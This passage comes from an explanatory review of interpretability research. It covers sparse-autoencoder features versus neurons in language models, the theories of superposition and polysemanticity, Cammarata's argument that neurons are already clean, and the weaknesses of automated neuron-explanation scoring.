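The most detailed example in the paper is a feature for Arabic script, which Arabic, Farsi and Urdu use. The researchers chose it because a simple rule based on character codes can identify the script. By this rule, 0.13 percent of the training tokens are Arabic script, but they make up 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 25 percent when the feature is barely active and 98 percent when its activation is above 5.

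The feature is highly specific at strong activations and much less so at weak ones. Bricken et al. argue that weak activations matter less because a feature's effect on the output grows with its activation, and most of this feature's total activation comes from Arabic text.

However, the feature does not cover all Arabic text. It does not activate on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but another Arabic feature does. When the tokeniser splits a character into two tokens, this feature activates on the second token and a different feature activates on the first. The concept of Arabic script is therefore not localised in a single feature either.

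To test whether the feature affects the model's output, Bricken et al. subtracted its contribution from the neuron activations. In a short Arabic passage, this made the model worse at predicting every token in Arabic script and better at predicting the full stop. They also fixed the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued the sequence "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10". In such experiments, the generated text matched the interpretation of the feature.

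Bricken et al. then looked for a neuron that responds to Arabic script as the feature does. Only one neuron had any Arabic script among its 20 strongest examples, of which one was Arabic, 18 were English and one was Cyrillic. The feature's direction has entries of magnitude at least 0.1 for 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. The neuron whose activation correlates best with the feature, number 489, responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic accounts for only a small fraction of its activity. It promotes Russian and Korean tokens, among others. Someone who examined the neurons one by one would probably never notice that the model represents Arabic script.

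The researchers studied three other features in the same way. They also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point, to see whether its autoencoder would find the same features.

| Feature | Correlation with a simple rule for the concept | What the best-matching neuron responds to | Correlation with the best match in the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Many non-English languages | 0.91 |
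| DNA sequences | 0.80 | Mostly text other than DNA | 0.92 |
| Base64, a way of writing data as text | 0.38 | Base64, code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses | 0.85 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | The same neuron as for Arabic | 0.92 |

The figure for base64 is low partly because the rule also counts hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature. The last column suggests that the features aren't specific to one training run. Across all features, the median correlation with the best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But Bricken et al. picked the four features in the table because they were easy to test, so the table doesn't describe a typical feature.

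Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and asked how many neurons each feature's direction involves. Four percent of the features each corresponded closely to a single neuron, another 4 percent to between two and ten neurons, and the remaining 92 percent were spread more widely. These figures warrant some caution because more than half of his features were extremely rare and shared a direction that he couldn't interpret.

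### Scoring features against neurons

Four hand-picked features can't show that features are generally better units than neurons, so one of the paper's authors scored a random sample of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored 412 activation intervals, each a set of examples from one part of a unit's activation range.

The maximum score was 14 points. The annotator gave up to 5 points for how well the activating tokens fitted his interpretation, and up to 3 each for his confidence in it, its specificity and its fit with the words that the unit promoted. He could add an extra point if some of the promoted words didn't fit but had clearly weaker effects. The median feature interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which means he couldn't form any hypothesis about what it represented.

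Geva et al.'s annotators, by contrast, had found at least one pattern in every neuron they examined. The two results are compatible because a neuron can easily pass Geva et al.'s test and fail Bricken et al.'s. The annotators saw only the strongest examples and could list several patterns for one neuron, whereas Bricken et al. sampled evenly from weak to strong activations and looked for one interpretation that covered them all. Neurons in Geva et al.'s 16-layer model may also be more readable than those in Bricken et al.'s one-layer model.

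The researchers also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, as an automatic judge. For each neuron or feature, Claude read 49 examples with their activations and wrote a short explanation. In a new conversation, it used only the explanation to predict the activations in 60 other examples. Its predictions correlated better with the true activations for features than for neurons.

In another test, Claude read an explanation of a feature or neuron and judged which tokens in a mixed set were likely to come next. The feature or neuron strongly promoted half of the tokens, and the other half were random. Claude's average accuracy was 74 percent for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This test is the more informative of the two because the autoencoder never had access to the model's output.

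The features' advantage over neurons on activations depends on how the text is sampled. Half of the scoring examples came from places where the unit was active, but most features are rarely active in ordinary text. When Bricken et al. reweighted the examples to match ordinary text, many features scored close to zero, while neurons' scores changed less. They attributed the low scores to the measure, which gives a feature that is almost always off a bad score if its explanation produces even a few false alarms. That is a reasonable defence, but it means the explanations are better at describing when a feature is active than at picking out those places in a large body of text.

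The researchers also left out 460 of the 4,096 features, about 11 percent, because they activated extremely rarely or never. Almost none of the extremely rare ones were interpretable. The researchers did not exclude any comparable group of neurons, so the comparison slightly favours features, but not by enough to explain a gap between 0 and 12.

### The control with shuffled weights

An autoencoder might find readable features only because text has readable patterns. To check this, Bricken et al. shuffled the numbers within each of the transformer's weight matrices, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled transformer's activations.

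Many of the features learned from the shuffled model responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of code or LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the researchers couldn't make sense of them. But a feature that responds to every instance of one word is trivial to explain, and when Claude predicted the features' activations from explanations of them, the median score was higher for the shuffled model than for the trained one.

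The trained model did better than the shuffled model on the other measures. Its features received higher human scores, and Claude's predictions of promoted tokens were no better than chance for the shuffled model. When single-token features were excluded, the trained model's features also had higher activation scores, while the shuffled model's features scored about as badly as neurons. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) later compared trained and randomly initialised models from Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes, and found similar automatic explanation scores in many settings.

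A good explanation of when a unit activates is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the concept. The case for learned features depends more on how they affect the model's output, and most annotation studies of neurons didn't measure such effects.

### How much of the layer the features capture

A set of features could be easy to interpret and still leave out most of what the layer does. The researchers measured this with the model's prediction error, or loss. Let L be the normal loss, L₀ the loss with all neuron activations set to zero, and L̂ the loss when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces them. The share of the layer's contribution that the features recover is

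(L₀ − L̂) / (L₀ − L)

Using the reconstruction from the autoencoder with 4,096 features in place of the layer's activations avoided 79 percent of the increase in loss caused by removing the layer. For example, if removing the layer raised the loss by 1, using the reconstruction would raise it by 0.21. The largest autoencoder, with 131,072 features, avoided 94.5 percent of the increase.

Bricken et al. warned that these figures can be misleading. Setting a whole layer to zero harms the model so much that almost any replacement looks good by comparison, and they could reach similarly high percentages by training a transformer with a small feed-forward layer from scratch. Some of the recovered loss may also come from features that nobody can interpret.

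The 512 neurons make up the layer, so they recover 100 percent of its computation, an advantage that the interpretability scores don't measure. A researcher who switches to features gets units that are easier to describe but loses part of the model's computation, and that part may be important for a given question.

### Feature splitting

Researchers choose how many features an autoencoder learns, and this choice affects what the features mean. With 512 features, the autoencoder had one for base64. With 4,096, it had three, and with 16,384 it had many more. Bricken et al. call this feature splitting.

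Of the three base64 features, one responds more to letters and another to digits. This distinction helps predict the next token because the tokeniser merges two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is unlikely to come before another digit. The third feature puzzled the researchers until they decoded its strongest examples and found ordinary text, which none of the strongest examples for the other two features contained.

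In one of the larger autoencoders, splitting produced over a hundred features that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. The L1 penalty may be partly responsible, because it is lower when one feature for "the in physics" is active than when separate features for "the" and "physics" are. But Bricken et al. thought the model probably represents some of these combinations as single features, because that allows more precise predictions. A model that only added up the effects of "the" and "physics" would raise the probability of every word that follows "the" and every word that occurs in physics, rather than just the nouns that follow "the" in physics.

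Bricken et al. suggested that the directions of related features form tight clusters, and that a small autoencoder finds one broad feature where a larger one finds several narrow ones. On this view, there may be no correct number of features. The number of meanings a neuron has also depends on how finely concepts are divided. A neuron that responds to all base64 text has three meanings rather than one if base64 is divided into three narrower concepts. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) argues that researchers use several non-equivalent definitions of "monosemantic", including responding to a coherent set of inputs, playing a single causal role and being impossible to split into smaller parts. The Arabic feature largely meets the first definition, but a larger autoencoder might well split it.

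Feature splitting doesn't justify treating this model's neurons as single concepts, though, because citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean don't form one concept at any sensible level of detail.

### From one small layer to larger models

The study gives strong evidence about this model but weaker evidence about others. Its layer of 512 neurons has to model all of the Pile, from DNA to legal text, and more concepts might have their own neurons in a wider layer. The neurons are also ungated, unlike those in most current models. One person, who helped write the paper, did all the human scoring. The features are not perfectly monosemantic either, as the Arabic feature's weak activations show. However, Bricken et al. argued that standard language-model training tends to favour neurons with mixed meanings, which would apply to larger models too.

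Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked on the same idea independently and published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* at about the same time. They used two Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. GPT-4 wrote the explanations, and GPT-3.5 used them to predict activations. The learned features scored higher than random directions, individual coordinates and the directions found by two standard statistical methods. The gap was large in the early layers but almost disappeared in the last one.

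Most of this comparison concerns the residual stream, whose coordinates are not strictly neurons. Cunningham et al. found those coordinates no easier to interpret than random directions.

In an appendix, they report "mixed success" with feed-forward neurons. Many features were more interpretable than neurons, but many others never activated. In one autoencoder with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half of the features were active enough to score, which left fewer usable features than neurons. Results were better in the early layers. Like Bricken et al.'s results, these favor features over neurons, but they are much weaker evidence.

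The paper helps answer one possible objection, that features score well only because there are so many of them and each can be narrow. In the residual stream of the smaller model, autoencoders with fewer features than the stream has dimensions produced features about as interpretable as those from larger autoencoders. They reconstructed the stream less accurately, however, and accuracy was a problem even for the larger ones. Replacing the stream in one layer of that model with its reconstruction raised perplexity from 25 to 40.

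The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five features from one layer, which the paper lists without selecting them, have scores from −0.11 to 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. The feature with the negative score was described as "actions performed by a subject or object", which could apply to almost any verb.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe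 itself as the bridge.

The features might have been copies of single neurons in earlier feed-forward layers, since those layers add their outputs to the residual stream. To test this, Templeton and colleagues took a random subset of features from the smallest autoencoder and correlated each with every neuron in all earlier layers. For 82 percent of these features, the highest correlation with any neuron was 0.3 or less. They also examined the best-matching neurons for some features and found almost no similarity in meaning between the neurons and the features.

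The low correlations show that most features are not neurons, but they don't by themselves show that neurons have mixed meanings. Correlations also fall when an autoencoder splits one concept into several features. The smallest autoencoder had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven. Suppose a neuron activated on every mention of San Francisco and nothing else, and eleven features each covered an equal share of those mentions. If all of them were simply on or off, the neuron's correlation with each feature would be about √(1/11), or 0.30, so a neuron with a single meaning would look like a poor match. The researchers used the smallest autoencoder for the comparison, but it had a million features and may already have split other broad concepts.

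Their direct comparisons provide better evidence. The researchers inspected random samples of 50 neurons and 50 features by hand and found that the neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts. They then had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, explain 100 random neurons and 100 random features and predict their activations. The features scored significantly higher on average. Features also did better when the same model rated, from 0 to 3, how well an explanation fitted the text that activated the unit. These results extend the earlier one to a large model in practical use, but the features come from the residual stream and the neurons from the feed-forward layers, so the two sets of units don't describe the same activations.

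The features left out many of the model's concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but even the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60 percent of them. About 65 percent of that autoencoder's features never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. A concept was much more likely to have its own feature if it occurred often in the training text. The researchers estimated that finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require an autoencoder with about a billion active features. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and that finding them with current methods would take more computation than training the model. Researchers have since questioned how large the features' advantage over neurons is.

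## Why would a network give one neuron several meanings?

Bricken et al. found a neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The best-known explanation for such mixing is superposition, in which the network has more features than neurons, so some neurons have to represent several. But the training objective can also reward mixing, mixing can begin by chance when training starts, and a neuron can follow a rule that people fail to recognise. The explanation matters because researchers can study neurons directly if the mixtures follow a rule, but have to separate the features first if they are combined arbitrarily.

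### Packing features into too few dimensions

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a toy network that compresses a list of features, x, into a shorter list of hidden values, h, and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the network's direction for one feature. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² over all features, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. In a language model, a feature's importance would be how much it helps to predict the next token. The other variable is sparsity, the share of inputs in which a feature is absent. Most features of text are very sparse. For example, few tokens relate to DNA or Hebrew.

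Given five features and two hidden values, the network stored more features as sparsity increased. When all features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 percent it stored all five as a pentagon.

This packing causes interference between features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes it using the inner product of two feature directions. If the product is zero, activating one feature doesn't change how active the other appears. If it is positive, activating one makes the other look active too.

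A smaller example shows when it helps to store more features than there are hidden values. Suppose three features share two hidden values, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The inner product of any two directions is −0.5. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and b is zero.

| Active features | Hidden values | Restored features | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
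| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 3 |

When only feature 1 is active, the other two readings are −0.5, and ReLU sets them to zero. Interference therefore causes errors only when at least two features are active together. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, the average error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. If the network instead gives features 1 and 2 one hidden value each and always outputs p for feature 3, the average error is p(1 − p).

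Packing in all three features and leaving one out give the same loss when each feature is active with probability p = 1/3. If features are active half the time, packing gives a loss of 0.56 and leaving one out gives 0.25. If they are active 1 percent of the time, the loss from packing is about 65 times smaller. The better option also depends on how important each feature is. With p = 0.1 and a third feature only a tenth as important as the others, packing gives a loss of 0.012 and leaving the third feature out gives 0.009, so leaving it out is better.

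Nearly perpendicular directions are much easier to pack into a space with many dimensions. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have an inner product of about 0.016 in magnitude, and the number of directions that can all be nearly perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### Does the argument apply to neurons?

The toy network applies no nonlinearity to its hidden values, so they resemble the residual stream more than they resemble neurons. If we apply ReLU to the hidden values in the example, feature 3 becomes (0, 0) and disappears. ReLU neurons can't have negative activations, so the patterns that two features produce across them can't have a negative inner product, and any overlap is positive, which is the harmful kind.

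This makes packing harder but not impossible. Elhage et al. also trained toy networks with ReLU in the hidden layer, and the neurons became polysemantic when the features were sparse enough. In a version that had to compute absolute values, the most important features tended to get their own neurons, while less important ones shared neurons.

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition-like compression in a typical transformer's residual stream but not in its neurons. She argues that having it everywhere would cause too much noise, that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit, and that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. The last point fits the standard design, in which all layers share one stream that is narrower than any feed-forward layer. She also cites a method from the AI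 startup Goodfire that splits a model's weights into simple parts. It yielded fewer active parts in the feed-forward layers than there are neurons, which is suggestive, though such a method can miss parts.

Researchers at Anthropic still take the other view of neurons. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) start from the premise that each neuron contributes to several features. They add that even perfectly separated features would have to communicate through the narrow stream, which creates connections between unrelated features. So both sides expect crowding in the stream but disagree about the neurons.

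### Mixed neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observed property of a neuron, and superposition is one possible cause of it. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reserves "superposition" for compression beyond the point where the network could keep every feature without loss. A neuron can carry several features well before that point.

The simplest case is a rotation. Suppose two neurons that can take negative values represent two features in the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions are orthogonal and there are no more features than neurons. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case, as well as concepts that don't correspond to directions and computations that don't break down into separate features. A comment on the post adds that a model may use concepts its researchers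 don't know. For example, a direction that tracks entropy might look like an odd mixture of examples to someone who had never studied thermodynamics.

Bricken and colleagues give a different reason, based on how language models are trained. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and the text has four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Only one occurs at a time, and each is followed by its own token.

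If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly when the neuron is on. The neuron is off three-quarters of the time, and then three tokens are equally likely and the loss is ln 3. The average loss is (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, two tokens are equally likely whether it is on or off, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The neuron with two meanings gives better predictions, although the model can't tell A from B.

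An on-off neuron conveys the most information when it is on half the time. A neuron for one rare concept is almost always off, so it conveys very little, and adding other concepts brings it closer to half. Whether mixing helps depends on the loss. With squared error on the four probabilities, both arrangements have a loss of exactly 0.5, so the mixture has no advantage. But the example has only one neuron. In a real layer, other neurons can help to separate A from B, and the extra information from a mixed neuron may help more or less than it does here.

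Chance could also produce neurons with several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues which found that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for every feature. A network starts with random weights, so some neuron will happen to respond slightly more than the others to a given feature, and training can strengthen that response until the neuron represents the feature. Sometimes the same neuron starts with the strongest response to two features. Extra neurons make this rarer but don't rule it out. If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, we would expect about five pairs of features to share a neuron, even though at least 900 neurons would have no feature.

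*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* points out that earlier studies of polysemanticity hadn't checked whether a neuron that seems to respond to several concepts is responding to one word with several senses. Geva et al.'s "press" neuron, which mixes journalism with pushing buttons, looks like an example. It can be explained without a shortage of neurons or an accident of initialisation.

### Attempts to train the mixing away

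Bricken et al. tried one-hot activations, in which only one neuron in the layer can be active at a time, so superposition is impossible. The neurons were still polysemantic, as the cross-entropy argument predicts. This is evidence that superposition doesn't cause most of the mixing, since removing it should otherwise have left neurons with one meaning each. The restriction is severe, because the layer can add only one value vector to the residual stream at each token.

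Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, used a gentler method. They replaced the usual activation function with

SoLU(z) = z · softmax(z)

where z is the list of numbers that enter the nonlinearity, and each is multiplied by its own softmax share. The inputs (4, 1, 1) become roughly (3.6, 0.05, 0.05), so a feature that relies on one neuron passes almost unchanged. The inputs (2, 2, 2) become (0.67, 0.67, 0.67), so a feature spread over three neurons loses two-thirds of its strength.

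In blinded tests, the share of neurons that people could quickly interpret rose from about 35 to 60 percent, with little or no loss in performance. But the models needed an extra normalisation step after the activation function to perform this well. This step rescales the activations, which can make a pattern of many small activations large again. The researchers found signs that some features had become easier to see while others were hidden more deeply. The tests measured readability but not specificity.

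In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) restricted the connections instead. They forced most of the model's weights to zero during training, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places. They then removed everything a model didn't need for a given simple task and compared the remaining circuit with the one from an ordinary model of similar prediction error. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. Ablating only the parts in a circuit made performance on its task collapse, so the sparse models did depend on those parts.

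One of the tasks was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit used two neurons in the first feed-forward layer. One responded to any quotation mark, and the other was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step used both neurons to copy the matching mark.

The sparse models were easier to interpret, but they needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because current chips are built for dense matrices. Gao et al. also had difficulty scaling them past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They tried to connect sparse models to existing dense ones through learned linear maps, which they call bridges. Without some such connection, a sparse model reveals little about the neurons of the models people use.

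*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extended the approach to individual weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually. This was not true of the dense models it tested, including the 70-million-parameter Pythia.

### The argument that neurons were clean all along

Nick Cammarata helped establish the superposition account. In *Zoom In* (2020), he, Chris Olah and others described polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. In October 2026, Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread the evidence, though he presents this as a working hypothesis.

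His alternative is recursive generalisation. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern, then extends to patterns related to it, and then to patterns related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated, though "diy" connects them.

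Much of the case rests on re-examining old examples. The most famous InceptionV1 neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade-press account of the essay, Cammarata found that the neuron detects V shapes, including foxes' faces and jets of water, and that round shapes push it in the opposite direction. If so, the neuron had a single meaning, which researchers had not thought to look for.

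The other example is a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons. *Zoom In* had presented this as superposition, in which later neurons could read the car feature from a combination of those neurons. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination. According to Leiphone's account, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and is symmetrical, which applies to both cars and dogs. This was the only circuit of its kind that Cammarata and Olah had shown, so losing it weakens the original case for superposition in InceptionV1. It does not affect Bricken et al.'s evidence from language models.

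Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were in the improved versions. If a shortage of neurons had made the original layer hard to interpret, the retrained layers should have been hard to interpret too, since they had the same number of neurons. The result is good evidence that the original layer had some other problem, though this depends on what counts as easy to interpret.

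For language models, the essay reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. About 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, about 7 percent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. Counting poles separately is sensible for gated neurons, but a neuron with two unrelated concepts of opposite sign would then count as two clean poles. Cammarata says the figure depends on how far down the activation range one looks. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds, though more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines.

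Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) concede in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's technical companion, that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They also ask whether a neuron does the same job in the network each time it activates, instead of whether the texts that activate it look alike.

The essay drew praise and scepticism. Chris Potts of Stanford University said it was little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of what happens inside leading models.

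*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) raised a more specific challenge. It measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent. The share of neurons fell as models grew, but the number rose, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. Each of those neurons could still have a single meaning, so this result doesn't refute Cammarata, but it makes a network of clean neurons look much less simple.

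The same study raises a doubt about mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks. Neurons in two such models looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router sent them. When the researchers grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. Some of the selectivity may therefore come from sorting the tokens into groups. The researchers had not yet run this check on the Qwen model that Tigges et al. studied.

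### What would tell the accounts apart?

Shrinking a layer should distinguish superposition from recursive generalisation. Under superposition, a network short of neurons should pack unrelated features together, whereas under recursive generalisation it should develop broader neurons. Cammarata shrank an early layer of InceptionV1. Leiphone reports that he cut it from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network, and that all ten were interpretable. One detected curves at angles that ten neurons had covered before.

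This is less decisive than it looks, because curves appear in nearly every photograph and the toy calculation above favours packing only when features are rare. Elhage et al. also found that networks short of space sometimes merge correlated features into one, which would explain many curve detectors becoming a general one without any new principle. Repeating the experiment in a language model, with concepts as rare and unrelated as Hebrew and DNA, would be a much harder test of Cammarata's account.

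Retraining the network from different random starting points would also help show why concepts share a neuron. If one concept grew out of the other, the same pairs should tend to share a neuron in every run. The pairs should mostly change between runs if the sharing is accidental or if the network has too few neurons to give each feature its own (superposition). Adding neurons could then separate those two causes, since superposition should disappear once there are enough neurons for every feature, while a few accidental pairs would remain.

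A neuron's output offers another test of superposition. A neuron shared by two unrelated features would add the same vector whichever one is active, so it should often add something irrelevant that other neurons have to cancel. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron promotes "John" for both. These results favour the view that many mixed neurons have a single function, although the method could miss any part of an output vector that it can't put into words.

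Tests of recursive generalisation also need a control for coincidence. In one of Leiphone's examples, a neuron that responds to rapeseed flowers comes to respond to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. With that many steps, a person could probably connect almost any two concepts. Researchers could ask people to link pairs of concepts, some random and some from real neurons, without telling them which are which. They could also check saved copies of the model from during training to see whether the proposed steps happened in that order. Bricken et al.'s mixed neuron would be a good place to start.

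## Can a neuron's strongest examples or a written description be trusted?

Researchers usually label a neuron by finding a pattern in the passages that activate it most strongly. Geva et al. did this with the 25 strongest prefixes, and later researchers used language models to find the patterns so that they could label every neuron in a model. These labels can depend heavily on the choice of text, and each may describe only a small part of what the neuron responds to.

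### The same unit on different texts

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried the procedure on BERT, a transformer that Google trained to represent sentences. They used four collections of text: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and novels. For each unit, they looked at the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most strongly.

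Among the Quora questions, unit 221 seemed to respond to those about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the sentences that activated it most strongly described events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these collections could have labelled the unit confidently, but the label would have depended on which collection they had.

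Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|
| Single units | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% |

The annotators found patterns as often for random directions as for single units, so finding a pattern doesn't show that a unit is special. At least one annotator saw a pattern in about half of the random sets. Geva et al. used one annotator per neuron, which makes mistaking chance similarities for a pattern more likely.

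Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. Each collection occupies its own region, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction differ between collections. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the top ten in any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic.

These units are coordinates of BERT's final-layer vector for a marker at the start of each sentence, not neurons in the strict sense. There is little reason to expect such coordinates to be more meaningful than random directions, so the result might be weaker for feed-forward neurons. But relying on one collection is risky for any type of unit.

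The units did carry some meaning. The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a unit's activation increased. This was true of about a quarter of unit-word pairs within a single collection, and of 1.9 percent in all four collections. The 1.9 percent is far more than chance would produce, but the drop from a quarter suggests that most patterns in one collection don't carry over to the others.

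### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) and applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in all.

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how Bills et al. carried out the first step, explanation. They ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through the model. For each neuron, they showed GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, along with the activation on every token. GPT-4 then wrote a short description, such as "years, specifically four-digit years".

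The other two steps, simulating and scoring, resemble what Bricken et al. later did with Claude. GPT-4 uses only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of new excerpts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

Most neurons are rarely active, so a few random excerpts would often contain no activity to predict. Bills et al. therefore used top-and-random scoring, which tests each description on five excerpts that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones.

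OpenAI's 307,200 neuron descriptions had an average score of only 0.151. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 scored at least 0.8 but that the "vast majority" scored poorly. It also found most of the well-explained neurons uninteresting.

A low score can mean that the neuron has no short description or that it has one GPT-4 failed to find. Lee and colleagues tried four simpler ways of presenting the examples. When GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, the average score for random neurons was about 0.12 in every format, so the prompt's layout was probably not the main problem.

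A further experiment by Bills et al., summarised by Atkinson and Feucht (2024) in *Automated Interpretability*, suggests that the neurons themselves are partly why their descriptions score poorly. Bills et al. searched layer 10 for directions that were easy to describe, alternately writing a description and adjusting the direction to fit it. These directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons, so GPT-4 could evidently describe some directions well. However, the search optimised the score itself, which accounts for an unknown part of the gap.

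### How a near-perfect score can hide most of a neuron

The invented chess neuron in the first section was readable but not specific. Top-and-random scoring can miss this fault, as another invented neuron shows. Suppose a collection has 100,000 excerpts, 400 of them about volcanoes, and the neuron has one of four activation values on each excerpt.

| Activation | Excerpts | Of these, about volcanoes | Total activation | Total from volcano excerpts |
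|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 450 |
| 5 | 450 | 180 | 2,250 | 900 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 0 | 94,500 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron's top 50 excerpts are all about volcanoes, but volcano excerpts provide only 1,550 of its total activation of 12,700, or 12 percent. The other 88 percent comes from text that the label "volcanoes" doesn't cover.

Suppose a simulator predicts 9 for every volcano excerpt and 0 for everything else. We score the label by the correlation between predicted and actual activations on five of the top excerpts and five random ones. In about three out of four tests, none of the random excerpts activates the neuron or mentions volcanoes, and the label gets a perfect score of 1. If one random excerpt on another subject has an activation of 2, the score is still 0.99. Over all 100,000 excerpts, the score is 0.41.

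### Testing the best descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the best-scoring descriptions. They sampled these from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8, which covered 0.6 percent of all the neurons. Their first test, which they call observational, treats a description as the claim that a neuron activates on all text that fits the description and on no other text.

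To check the "all" part, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put each one in a sentence. To check the "no other" part, they searched a large body of text for places where the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the description. They also checked the test sentences by hand.

On average, a neuron activated on 64 percent of the examples that fitted its description (precision). For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Only 50 percent of the examples that activated a neuron fitted its description (recall). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56.

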